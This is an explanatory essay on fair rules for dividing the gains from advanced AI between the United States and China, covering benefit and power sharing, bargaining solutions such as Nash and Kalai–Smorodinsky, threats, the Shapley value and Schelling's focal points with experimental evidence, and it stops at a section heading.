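# Fair rules for dividing the gains from advanced AI between rival states

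## What would rival states be dividing, and why does an obvious rule matter?

Dividing the gains from advanced AI means deciding how countries should split the computing power, technology, money and new resources it may bring. If market forces and security policy decide the split, the value will collect in a few rich companies and technologically dominant states, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts for AI-driven science. The United States and China are the central pair. They control far more AI computing power than any other country, and Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race to human-level AI as a series of moves between them. Other countries supply chips, data, workers and customers, and have their own claims to the gains.

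Washington already sets some terms for dividing AI chips and the revenue from them. In 2026 the US Department of Commerce approved sales of the H200, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, to around ten Chinese firms, each of which may buy up to 75,000, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fudan University. US rules from January of that year also require part of the revenue from such sales to go to the US government. In a bargain between the two governments, both would have to agree on the terms. A state that agreed to slow its AI program, or to let foreign inspectors into its data centers, would want something in return, and the two sides would have to settle how much.

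### Chips, access, money and perhaps space

Most writing on the subject uses the term "benefit sharing". *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The paper divides what a country or company could share into the resources used to produce AI, the resulting AI systems, and the income those systems earn.

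The resources to be divided include skilled staff, data, knowledge of training methods and, above all, compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. Compute is expensive. Of two models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 used an estimated $78 million worth of compute in training, and Google spent $191 million on compute for Gemini Ultra. Compute is also easy to divide, because an owner can sell or donate chips, or rent out time on them over the internet and later adjust or withdraw that access.

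Access means use of a finished model. The developer can offer it through an application, through a programming interface that keeps the model on the developer's machines, or by publishing the model's files for anyone to download. The income could go abroad as cash, stock in AI companies, or through a global fund.

Clare, Manning and Dennis explain in their summary of the report that each option has its own drawback. Chips and know-how let the recipient build its own systems, but they spread technology with military uses and could slow progress at the frontier. Access may be simpler to arrange, but someone has to guard against misuse. Money is the most flexible, but it may leave the recipient with no say in how AI develops.

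Money also has the most claimants. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that countries other than a leading AI company's home country also have legitimate claims on its profits, because the value may depend on workers, users, data, supply chains, public research and energy in many places. Ways to pay these claims include royalties, taxes at the source of the income and internationally governed funds.

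Resources in space are a more distant possibility. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) suggests that if AI progress goes very fast, a deal could include the sun's energy output or helium-3 from the moon, a possible fuel for nuclear fusion. *How to Make the Future Better*, from the research organization Forethought, warns that space resources matter for power as well as wealth, because a country able to grab unowned resources in the solar system could gain more from a temporary technological lead. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes another danger, that a free-for-all could destroy some of the resources because claimants might burn them just to arrive first. The essay *on owning galaxies*, however, ridicules the assumption that today's property rights would survive the arrival of vastly superior AI at all. Nobody knows the quantities involved, so an early agreement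 about space would have to fix percentages or territories rather than amounts.

Sharing some of these things leaves the owner with less. A chip running in Shanghai can't run in Texas at the same time, and two states can't both spend the same dollar or use the same ton of helium-3. But the inventor of a training method still has it after a rival copies it. Access to models lies in between. Copying a model's files costs almost nothing, but every answer the model produces takes chip time, so promising equal access partly means promising chips. This is why *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing facilities even for models that anyone may use.

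If the United States shares a training method with a rival, it can still use the method but loses its advantage. Safety techniques are the easiest case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States already shares tracking data with China so that satellites do not collide. Governments have to decide whether to share such knowledge, but an allocation rule (a formula or principle that fixes each party's share) would have to cover chips, chip time, money and territory, where the question is how much each side gets.

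### When a benefit becomes power

Dennis and colleagues list several reasons governments may share the gains from AI: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' wish to develop and regulate technology for themselves, and the geopolitical interests of the leading AI states. Justen develops the last of these, the only one that gives the United States much reason to share with China. In this argument, the United States acts out of self-interest, giving up something it can spare in return for a commitment that makes it safer, much as the Marshall Plan rebuilt Western Europe after the Second World War and gained the United States allies and markets.

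In Justen's view, such trades could draw countries into a coalition that follows common safety rules by compensating them for the burden of regulation. They could also protect an American lead, giving the leading project time to slow down and do more safety work. In one example, a competitor receives narrow AI models suited mainly to defense and in exchange credibly commits to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the files of American models.

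Justen doubts that this would be enough when demands are large, and distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the relative power of giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which changes it. Examples of power sharing include giving the recipient the files of the most advanced models, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the most advanced systems are built and used. Justen admits that the distinction is blurry, since a very large payment that the giver can never take back also makes the recipient stronger.

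A state that shares AI can limit the risk in many ways. The United States could offer models one to three generations old, limit their speed, monitor their use, or allow chips to run existing models but not to train new ones. It could also keep the ability to cut off access at any time. But these safeguards make the access poor compensation. If China stopped its most advanced program in return for access that the United States could revoke, it would be making a lasting concession for a temporary benefit. Justen concludes that a concession of that size may require a share of power.

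Any division of gains large enough to matter to the United States and China, the two leading states, is probably a division of power too. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations, in part through the resources that support national strength. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that even the computers in a joint safety laboratory could help a rival's strategic programs, although each side would find it easier to notice such work on machines that both use.

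### The parts of a bargain

Bargaining theory names the parts of such a problem, and a small example shows them all. Ana and Ben own adjoining plots of land. Sold separately, Ana's plot would bring $90,000 and Ben's $60,000. A builder offers $200,000 for both.

If they cannot agree, Ana gets $90,000 and Ben gets $60,000, which is the disagreement point. A joint sale brings in $50,000 more than separate sales, and this extra is the surplus. Ana will refuse anything under $90,000 and Ben anything under $60,000, so the bargaining range, meaning the deals both prefer to no deal, gives Ana between $90,000 and $140,000.

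Several allocation rules land inside it:

| Rule | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the whole price | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Halve the surplus | $115,000 | $85,000 |
| Divide in proportion to the separate prices | $120,000 | $80,000 |

All three are simple, and Ana could credibly defend any of them, but she prefers the last and Ben prefers the first. With $20,000 at stake, they could argue until the builder loses patience.

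Suppose that neighbors in their town have always split the price equally in such sales. Ana expects Ben to propose half, Ben expects Ana to expect it, and they sign. Half is then a focal point, an outcome that parties converge on because each expects the other to see it as the obvious one. This works only if the custom is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. If Ana suspects that Ben has never heard of the custom, she may still try for $120,000.

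States face a harder version of the problem than Ana and Ben, who can look up what each plot would sell for on its own. For rival states, the disagreement point is the outcome of a race that nobody has run yet, and each side's estimate of that outcome depends partly on secrets. Two of the three rules in the table cannot produce a number without that estimate.

### Many acceptable splits, and the trouble of choosing one

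The optimistic argument begins with the claim that the bargaining range is wide. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a situation in which neither the United States nor China knows which of them would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Without a deal, one side gets nearly everything and the other nearly nothing. If both would rather have a large share for certain than take that gamble, some split is better for both than racing, just as two homeowners can both benefit from insuring each other against fire. In Forethought's numerical model, an even split is better for both unless one side's chance of winning is above roughly 92 percent.

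The result assumes that both sides agree on the odds, expect an outright winner, and trust the deal to hold. Forethought regards early deals between major powers as the most promising kind it considers, but also the least tractable.

If the assumptions are close enough, there is a wide range of splits that both sides would accept. That makes a deal possible, but it also leaves a lot to haggle over. Every point one side gains within the range comes from the other, and each has reason to hold out because it knows the other would still accept less. Meanwhile, as it becomes clearer who is winning, the likely winner has less to insure against, and the expected surplus from a deal shrinks on average.

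An obvious rule would help by giving both sides a place to stop. A government has a good reason to refuse to go below 50 percent, but once it lets itself be talked down to 48, it has no good answer when the other side asks for 46. The economist Thomas Schelling made this observation famous. It requires only that each side see the rule as the natural stopping place and expect the other to see it too, not that the rule be just in some deeper sense. Fairness still matters because a split that one side regards as an insult is unlikely to meet that condition.

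A second argument for settling on a rule is that if states expect shares to follow strength, they will spend the years before any negotiation getting stronger. Suppose a state with strength *a*, facing a rival with strength *b*, receives the fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*). Two equal states get half each. If one builds up by 10 percent and the other does not, its share rises to 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4 percent. When the prize is a large part of the future world economy, the extra 2.4 percentage points will pay for a lot of data centers. The rival has the same incentive, so both build up and return to half, having spent money and attention on competing for a larger share that could have gone into making AI safer.

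Justen describes a version of this as a perverse incentive: if countries believe the United States will pay them to slow down, they may speed up first to have more to sell. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a similar warning in its work on space governance. The timing of a deal may help avoid this problem. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that deals made while the parties share the same ignorance about the future tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power.

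A fixed rule removes the incentive to jockey for position only if states can't easily change its inputs. Equal halves and shares by population meet that condition, at least over a decade. A rule that divided the gains in proportion to installed compute would make the jockeying worse. States must also believe that the rule will survive the negotiation, and even then they will want strength for ordinary security reasons.

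The effect of a deal on the race also depends on what the states share. Dennis and colleagues write that a promise of shared benefits can calm a race by making it less harmful to lose, but that under some models of competition, certain kinds of sharing can intensify it. If the leader shares AI technology and the gap narrows, a laggard that would have stayed out may decide that it can win. Sharing money narrows the gap less directly, which is a reason to treat dividing income and dividing chips as separate problems.

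### The view that power will decide

Many people who study rivalry between states would consider fairness beside the point, because they think the stronger side gets the larger share and talk of fairness comes afterward, with no effect on the division. Friedman recently took a closely related position in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, which criticizes AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, 2026). He argues that a common danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead, who sees whose research, or who gains once development slows. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China but would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

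If he is right, the bargaining range is empty, so there is no deal for a rule to pick. He and Forethought disagree about what states want. Forethought assumes the two powers care about how many resources they end up with, so both can gain from a deal. If a state cares only about being ahead of its rival, one side's gain is the other's loss and there is no surplus to divide. Real governments presumably care about both, but nobody has measured how much they care about each.

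Even if there is a range of deals that both states would accept, a formula for dividing the gains might be worthless. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, charges that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses national power to block their enforcement (NIPP 2026). A government that believed this would put little value on China's agreement to any formula, however fair. Others would keep the division of gains out of safety talks. When the United States and China said in 2026 that they would resume official AI safety talks after a two-year halt, a column in Jewish World Review urged them not to negotiate a package deal, arguing that existential risks should not become bargaining chips.

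Critics who want more equal sharing are no more hopeful that fairness will bring it about. Wiaterek and Snoeij write in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that international benefit sharing has rarely reduced imbalances of power. Poorer countries supply genetic material for medical research but usually don't get the resulting products, and most have been left behind in space exploration despite the principle that it should benefit all humankind. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the same of AI while the United States and China dominate it.

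The two views predict different divisions. If power determines the split, shares should track strength and change when it changes, and equal shares should appear only between equals. If obviousness matters, bargainers should settle on simple divisions, such as halves or equal limits, even where one of them could have held out for more. Power could also have a partial effect, by setting the limits of the bargaining range or by determining which of several simple rules the parties consider. Anyone studying a case in which the weaker party got an equal share would therefore need to look closely at what the stronger one received elsewhere.

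## What split does bargaining theory recommend?

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement. Its methods pick one deal as the solution, based on the possible deals and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal. For a race between the United States and China, the best-known methods give answers ranging from an even split to one in which the leading country takes nearly everything.

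### What the race is worth to each side

In the Forethought model behind the 92 percent figure, the winner of the race ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1 (the units are arbitrary). If the two countries make a deal, they divide the 10,000 between them. Forethought assumes that both countries value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, which is 4 for 10,000 units and 0 for 1 unit.

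At even odds, then, the race offers each country an average utility of 2. A guaranteed 100 units has the same utility, so each country would be equally happy with either. Economists call this guaranteed amount the race's "certainty equivalent". An equal split would give each country 5,000 units.

If the odds are uneven and the United States wins with probability *p*, the race is worth 10^(4*p*) units to the United States and 10^(4(1 − *p*)) units to China. The utility of 5,000 units is about 3.7, so the United States prefers an equal split to the race when 4*p* is below 3.7, or when its chance of winning is below about 92 percent. By the same test, China accepts an equal split when the American chance is above about 8 percent.

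Much of this tolerance comes from measuring utility with a logarithm. In a simpler example, Forethought measures utility as the square root of resources, which describes a state less afraid of losing. With square roots in the US–China model, the leader would refuse an equal split once its chance of winning passed about 70 percent. If each country valued every additional unit equally, a country with a 70 percent chance would want 7,000 units, its rival would want 3,000, and a deal would create no surplus. With logarithms, the limit also falls from 92 percent to 85 percent if the loser keeps 100 units. Nobody knows which curve describes a government, so the 92 percent is best read as an illustration of how wide the range could be.

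### Six answers at 70 percent odds

Suppose both governments agree that the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 10^2.8, or about 631 units, to the United States and 10^1.2, or about 16 units, to China. Any deal that gives the United States between 6.3 and 99.8 percent of the 10,000-unit total is better for both than racing. The surplus is 10,000 − 631 − 16 = 9,353 units.

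Some rules need little theory. An equal split gives 50:50. Shares equal to the odds of winning give 70:30, so each side gets, without the risk, what the race would bring it on average. A third rule gives each side its sure-thing equivalent and halves the surplus, as Ana and Ben could have done with their two plots. The United States then gets 631 + 4,677 = 5,308 units and China gets 16 + 4,677 = 4,693, or about 53:47.

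The mathematician John Nash took a more abstract approach. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what conditions any reasonable solution should meet. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, sets them out as four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** No other possible deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
- **Symmetry.** If the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they get equal utility.
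- **Scale invariance.** The choice of deal does not depend on the units in which anyone measures either side's utility.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If a deal is the solution to a large set of options, it stays the solution when some of the other options disappear.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two sides' utilities under a deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities without one, the Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂). At that point, any shift that raises one side's gain by 1 percent lowers the other's by 1 percent.

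In the example, if the United States gets *x* units, the product is (log *x* − 2.8)(log(10,000 − *x*) − 1.2). It peaks at about 6,885 units, a split of 69:31, where the gains are 1.04 and 2.29 and the product is 2.38. The peak is fairly flat, so an equal split still gives 2.25.

The fourth axiom is the most disputed, and Nalebuff shows why with an example. Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe is full after two thirds. The Nash solution gives them half each, just as it would if both wanted the whole serving, because the axiom treats the options ruled out by Abe's smaller appetite as "irrelevant". Abe gets 75 percent of what he wanted and Bea gets 50 percent.

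In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with monotonicity, which requires that if the possible deals improve for one side, that side should not end up with less. The resulting rule gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the highest utilities each side could get in a deal the other would still accept, the split satisfies (*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*b*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*b*₂ − *d*₂). Abe would get 40 percent of the broccoli and Bea 60 percent, so each would get 60 percent of what they wanted.

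The best possible deal for the United States gives it 9,984 units and China 16, raising American utility by 1.20. The best possible deal for China gives it 9,369 units and the United States 631, raising Chinese utility by 2.77. A 65:35 split, with 6,511 units for the United States and 3,489 for China, gives each country about 84.5 percent of its largest possible gain.

In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) dropped scale invariance and derived a family of rules. The best known is the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides the same gain in utility: *u*₁ − *d*₁ = *u*₂ − *d*₂. In the example, log *x* − 2.8 must equal log *y* − 1.2, where *y* is China's amount. The American share must therefore be 10^1.6 (nearly 40) times the Chinese share, which gives a split of 97.5:2.5.

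This result follows from the logarithmic scale, on which equal gains mean that both sides multiply their sure-thing equivalents by the same number, here about 15.5. The United States starts from 631 units and China from 16, and the deal preserves that ratio. This split is the same as the one from Ana's favorite rule, which divides in proportion to what each side would get alone. If the two countries measured their gains over the race in units of resources, equal gains would mean a 53:47 split.

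| Rule | US : China | What the parties must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 : 50 | Nothing about the race |
| Halve the surplus over sure-thing equivalents | 53 : 47 | Odds, payoffs and attitudes to risk |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 65 : 35 | Odds, payoffs and attitudes to risk |
| Nash | 69 : 31 | Odds, payoffs and attitudes to risk |
| Shares equal to winning odds | 70 : 30 | Odds |
| Equal gains in log utility | 97.5 : 2.5 | All of the above, and a common scale of utility |

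Bargaining theory narrows the American share from anywhere between 6.3 and 99.8 percent to between 50 and 70 percent, if we set aside the last row, which few people would defend as fair once they saw the number. But 20 percent of two great powers' future resources is still an enormous amount to disagree about, and each side can cite a respectable principle for the end of the range it prefers.

Even a single principle can justify opposite splits. Nalebuff once negotiated with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to divide $5 million in savings on ingredients. The larger company asked for 80 percent, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more dollars to gain as much satisfaction. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little, the larger company could easily give up 80 percent. Both sides were demanding equality, but the larger company measured what each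 side gained from the deal, while Nalebuff's side measured what each gave up compared with its ideal.

The same thing happens in the race. If both sides gain the same amount of log utility, the United States gets 97.5 percent. If both sides give up the same amount of log utility, measured from their best conceivable deals, it gets 51.6 percent, because those deals are so close in size (9,984 and 9,369 units). The United States would therefore presumably favor the equal-gains rule.

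### Offers and counteroffers

Axioms describe a good outcome but not how the two sides reach it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) suggested a second approach: modeling the negotiation itself as a game and seeing what outcome results. In the simplest such game, each side makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the demands fit within the total, both sides get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get their no-deal outcome.

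Every efficient split in the bargaining range is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its demand alone. If China is certain to demand 60 percent, the best American demand is 40 percent, and if China is certain to demand 10 percent, the best American demand is 90 percent. Nash chose among these equilibria by supposing that the two sides are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. As this uncertainty shrinks, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

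Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, found another way to get a single answer. Two players take turns proposing a division, for as long as they like, and delay is costly. After each refusal, the prize is worth only a fraction *d*₁ of its former value to player 1 and *d*₂ to player 2. A sensible proposer offers the other player exactly what that player could get by refusing and proposing next. If player 1 keeps *x* when proposing and player 2 keeps *y* when proposing, then 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y* and 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives

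*x* = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If both fractions are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the shares of equally patient players approach half each. Otherwise, greater patience brings a larger share. If player 1 has a fraction of 0.95 and player 2 has 0.9, player 1 gets 69 percent, but with the fractions reversed it gets 34 percent, even though it still goes first. The split also depends on how delay reduces payoffs. In Rubinstein's model, if each refusal reduces a player's payoff by a fixed amount instead of a fraction, and the first proposer loses less per refusal, the first proposer gets everything.

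The split this model recommends for a race at 70:30 depends on where the race enters the bargaining, according to the results surveyed in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). Suppose first that either side can leave to race after refusing an offer. Two equally patient countries would then agree on 5,000 units each. The United States can threaten to leave, but the race is worth only 631 units to it, so China can ignore the threat. The split stays 50:50 until the American odds reach about 92 percent. Beyond that point, the United States gets just enough to keep it from leaving.

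Now suppose each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse and the race decides everything. The better-placed side has less to fear from a collapse, so the outcome approaches the Nash solution, 69:31. Two countries that kept training stronger models while their diplomats talked would be closer to this second situation, since a breakthrough could end the talks at any time. If they froze their programs first, the case for an even split would be much stronger.

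Binmore and colleagues warn that seemingly small changes to these models can alter the results. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, for instance, used a similar model and reached very different conclusions about exits. Rubinstein's model can also stop giving a single answer if the parties are very patient and can divide the prize only in fairly coarse steps. If a dollar must be divided in whole cents and each delay reduces its value by less than 1 percent, any division can be an equilibrium.

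In the Forethought model, delay shrinks the expected surplus even if neither country is impatient. Suppose that news next year will move the American odds from 70 percent to either 50 or 90, with equal probability. The surplus is 9,353 units today but would average only 7,908 after the news. If the countries always halve the surplus, the United States can expect about 5,910 units by waiting, compared with 5,308 now, while China can expect about 3,880, compared with 4,693. The leader therefore has a reason to stall. But the amounts the two countries can expect from waiting add up to less than 10,000, so China could offer a 60:40 split today that leaves both better off than if they waited. Forethought concludes more generally that the country behind should be willing to give up part of its share for an early deal.

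### Odds and fears that the other side cannot see

All these calculations assume that the parties know each other's odds and preferences. Nash explicitly assumed that each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Two companies negotiating a contract may come close to this, but rival governments do not, and each has a motive to mislead the other.

A state could gain a lot by misleading its rival about its odds. Under the Nash solution, if the United States convinced China that the American odds were 80 percent when they were 70, the American share would rise from 69 to 78 percent. If the two states split the surplus equally, the same deception would raise the American share only from 53 to 58 percent. If shares equaled the odds, the American share would rise by the full 10 points.

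A state could also lie about how much it fears losing. The Nash solution gives less to the side that is more afraid, because that side gains more from any deal. If China believed that the United States valued resources by their square root, while China still valued them by the logarithm, the American share would rise from 69 to 89 percent with no change in the odds. An intelligence service might be able to estimate a rival's computing power, but it has little hope of measuring how much the rival's leaders fear defeat. The leaders may not know themselves, and their successors may feel differently.

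China would have the same incentives, and would claim to have made a secret breakthrough or to be comfortable with risk. If neither side believes the other, they can't calculate the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and will have to argue about its inputs. An equal split avoids this argument because it ignores the odds. A country that really is ahead will resent that, but in this model it would still gain from accepting.

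### Threats that improve a bargaining position

The analysis so far assumes that the no-deal outcome is fixed, but states can change it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to bargainers who make threats. In this variable-threats model, each side first commits to an action it will take if the talks fail. These threats determine the disagreement point, and the two sides then divide the gains by the Nash solution. A threat can get a side a better deal even if carrying it out would hurt that side, provided it would hurt the other side enough.

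The 70 percent example shows how. Imagine that each country can commit to a campaign of sabotage that would start if talks failed. It would destroy nine tenths of whatever the rival ended up with and cost the attacker half of its own resources. The Nash solution then gives these splits, with the American share first:

| | China makes no threat | China threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **US makes no threat** | 69 : 31 | 58 : 42 |
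| **US threatens** | 71 : 29 | 62 : 38 |

Each country does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and they settle on 62:38. China gains more from the exchange of threats because the United States has the better fallback and so has more to lose. If they reach a deal, neither country carries out any sabotage. But the threats have cut what each would get without a deal to a twentieth of its former value, and that is all they will get if the talks fail because of a misunderstanding or a change of government.

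The model requires binding threats. Binmore and colleagues stress this condition but, following Schelling, doubt that bargainers can often meet it, because a government whose threat had failed would usually rather not wreck its own economy by carrying it out. Advanced AI could make the condition easier to meet. Forethought imagines states handing retaliation to AI systems that would carry it out even when it no longer served any purpose. This is meant to enforce an agreement, but the same systems could commit a state to a threat before any agreement existed.

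The danger exists only if the division rule takes account of the disagreement point. If both governments expected an equal split regardless, sabotage threats would not change it, unless the country making them could leave itself better off after a breakdown than with half. This is a practical advantage of simple rules, since a formula that adjusts more closely for each side's alternatives gives a state a greater reward for ruining its rival's.

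### Three or more states

When more than two countries bargain, they need to know what each possible coalition could achieve. The standard way to divide the gains is then the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If the countries joined the agreement one at a time, each would add some amount to the total gains. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so each country's share is the average amount it adds across all possible orders.

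Suppose a deal between the United States and China creates 6,000 units, and the total rises to 9,000 if a third state, which makes essential chipmaking equipment, joins. No other combination creates anything. The three states can join in six possible orders. The third state adds 3,000 units in the two orders where it arrives last and nothing in the other four, so its Shapley value is 6,000/6, or 1,000 units. The United States and China get 4,000 each.

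The Shapley value also rewards a party for deals that never happen. In an example from Binmore and colleagues, one seller faces two possible buyers. Put in dollars, one buyer would pay up to $300,000 for a house and the other up to $100,000. In an ordinary sale, the high bidder buys the house at a price between the two figures and the low bidder gets nothing. The Shapley value gives the low bidder about $16,700 because its presence strengthens the seller's bargaining position. A middle power that could sell its chips or energy to either the United States or China is in a similar position and would probably want to be paid for it.

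Most countries have no such leverage. A country that adds nothing to any coalition has a Shapley value of zero, however poor or populous it is. If its consent matters for other reasons, the rule will not reflect that unless someone assigns the consent a value. The calculation also becomes unwieldy as more countries join, because every coalition needs an agreed value. Three countries can form four coalitions of two or more members, and ten can form more than a thousand.

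Modeling the negotiation doesn't identify a single split either. Avner Shaked showed that when three reasonably patient players take turns making proposals, and everyone must agree, any division can be an equilibrium. One way to get a unique answer is to base the split explicitly on power. In work by Sákovics and a coauthor on bargaining among many parties, the outcome depends on how open conflict would end if the talks failed, and the parties move toward agreement through a series of partial deals that reflect their relative strength. This approach requires every party to accept the same forecast of the conflict.

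### Fairness inside the axioms

Under almost every rule in the table, the country with better odds gets more, and sabotage benefits the country that commits it. A skeptic could conclude that power decides the split and fairness has no real role. But Binmore and colleagues say that their branch of the theory, which tries to predict what rational bargainers will do, has only "peripheral relevance" to what makes an agreement just.

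However, the axioms can also be read as principles of fairness. In one reading, described by Nalebuff, the parties accept Nash's axioms because they consider them fair, and then accept the solution because it follows from them. Symmetry is the clearest case, since equal treatment of parties in the same position is among the most basic principles of fairness, although Nash himself justified it by assuming equal bargaining skill. Under monotonicity, a party cannot end up worse off because its opportunities improved. Saglam traces the egalitarian solution to the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst off.

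On this reading, bargaining theory is partly a catalog of fairness principles that shows which of them conflict. Negotiators can use it to see what a set of principles implies before they agree to it. For example, anyone who insists on efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives is committed to a 69:31 split.

But the axioms address fairness only in dividing the gains from a deal, and they take the starting point as given. If the United States has 70 percent odds, the formulas treat that figure the same whether the country bought more chips or stopped China from buying them. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, a discussion of how textbooks present the subject, questions the assumption that a solution should depend only on the utilities of the possible outcomes. Under that assumption, population, past contributions and broken promises matter only if they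 affect those utilities, yet they are among the reasons governments are most likely to give for calling an offer unfair.

Vanderschraaf (2018) objects to the standard approach on different grounds, arguing that it requires more knowledge than real bargainers have and yields disappointing results. He treats solutions to bargaining problems as conventions, which people can reach by learning from experience or by choosing whichever option stands out. Two governments could follow such a convention without agreeing on the odds of a race or on how much each fears losing it.

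## What makes one division stand out as the obvious one?

Thomas Schelling asked his students where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. According to the American Economic Association, many said they would go to the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Plenty of other places would have worked just as well, but the students chose Grand Central because they expected the stranger to choose it too.

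In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling used puzzles like this to explain how people coordinate without communicating. He argued that rivals who want different things can do this too, and that the same process shapes negotiations in which the parties talk freely.

### Rivers, halves and precedents

*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) retells Schelling's example of two army commanders who each want as much ground as possible but would rather stop than fight. If a river runs between the armies, both can halt there without communicating. The river may leave one army with less land, but its commander accepts the line because neither side has reason to expect a halt anywhere else.

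Rivers, equal splits, round numbers and precedents all attract agreement for much the same reason. Both sides can see that each differs from the alternatives next to it. A line 300 meters beyond the river looks much like one 400 meters beyond it, just as 48 percent looks much like 46. A precedent stands out because both sides remember it.

Schelling tried a small version of the commanders' problem. Two players, A and B, each had to name heads or tails. If both named heads, A got $3 and B got $2. If both named tails, A got $2 and B got $3. If they differed, neither got anything. Heads usually comes first in speech, and 16 of 22 A's chose it. So did 15 of 22 B's, accepting a dollar less for a better chance of a match.

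Schelling thought that two sides need such clues even when they can talk, because haggling alone gives neither side a place to stop. He concluded that the outcome must be "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat". Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, quotes this passage and concludes that bargaining is essentially a coordination problem.

Schelling also argued from deadlines. Suppose talks end at midnight. In the last seconds, each side must send a final position with no time to hear a reply, so each must again guess what the other will choose. If both know they would then settle on the river, neither has a good reason to accept less at ten o'clock. This argument works best when the deadline is fixed, but governments can usually extend theirs.

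### What happens when one side loses by the clue

Schelling's own tests were informal. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's *The Nature of Salience* (1994) reports controlled experiments on games in which players have identical interests and gain only by matching each other's choices. Other researchers have since repeated and extended this work, and Isoni and colleagues consider it established that people find focal points easily in such games.

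*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports experiments that included games in which the players preferred different outcomes. Two people each chose X or Y without communicating, and earned money only if they matched. When both options paid each player $5, 76 percent chose X. At that rate, two random players match 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they toss coins.

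In the other versions, one option paid the first player more and the other paid the second player more. With payoffs of $5.10 and $5, the matching rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from tossing coins. It was 46 percent with $6 and $5, and 47 percent with $10 and $5. When Parravano and Poulsen tripled all the payoffs in 2015, players became more likely to choose the prominent option only in games where their interests did not conflict.

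Level-k reasoning, one of the two main theories of focal points, can explain why a ten-cent difference in payoffs disrupts coordination so much. It assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player acts on impulse, a level-1 player responds to the expected choice of a level-0 player, and so on. Suppose a level-1 player sees a 53 percent chance that an impulsive opponent will pick the option that pays the opponent more. Going along with the opponent is then worth 0.53 × $5 = $2.65 on average, and holding out for $5.10 is worth 0.47 × $5.10 = $2.40, so the player gives way. If both players reason like this, each picks the other's favorite and they fail to coordinate. When the better payoff is $6, holding out is worth $2.82, so both hold out and fail again. Crawford and colleagues found this pattern: players tended to give way at $5.10 and to hold out at $6 and $10.

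In team reasoning, the other main theory, each player asks which rule would work best if both followed it, and then follows that rule rather than trying to predict the opponent. "Choose the one that stands out" is a good rule for a team even if it costs one member ten cents. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) reports behavior that fits this theory, although some players whom the clue favored did not take the advantage.

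People may use both kinds of reasoning, depending on the game. Two rival governments seem more likely to start by predicting each other than by thinking as a team. If so, Crawford's results are a reason not to rely on a clue that visibly favors one of them.

### Claiming objects on a table

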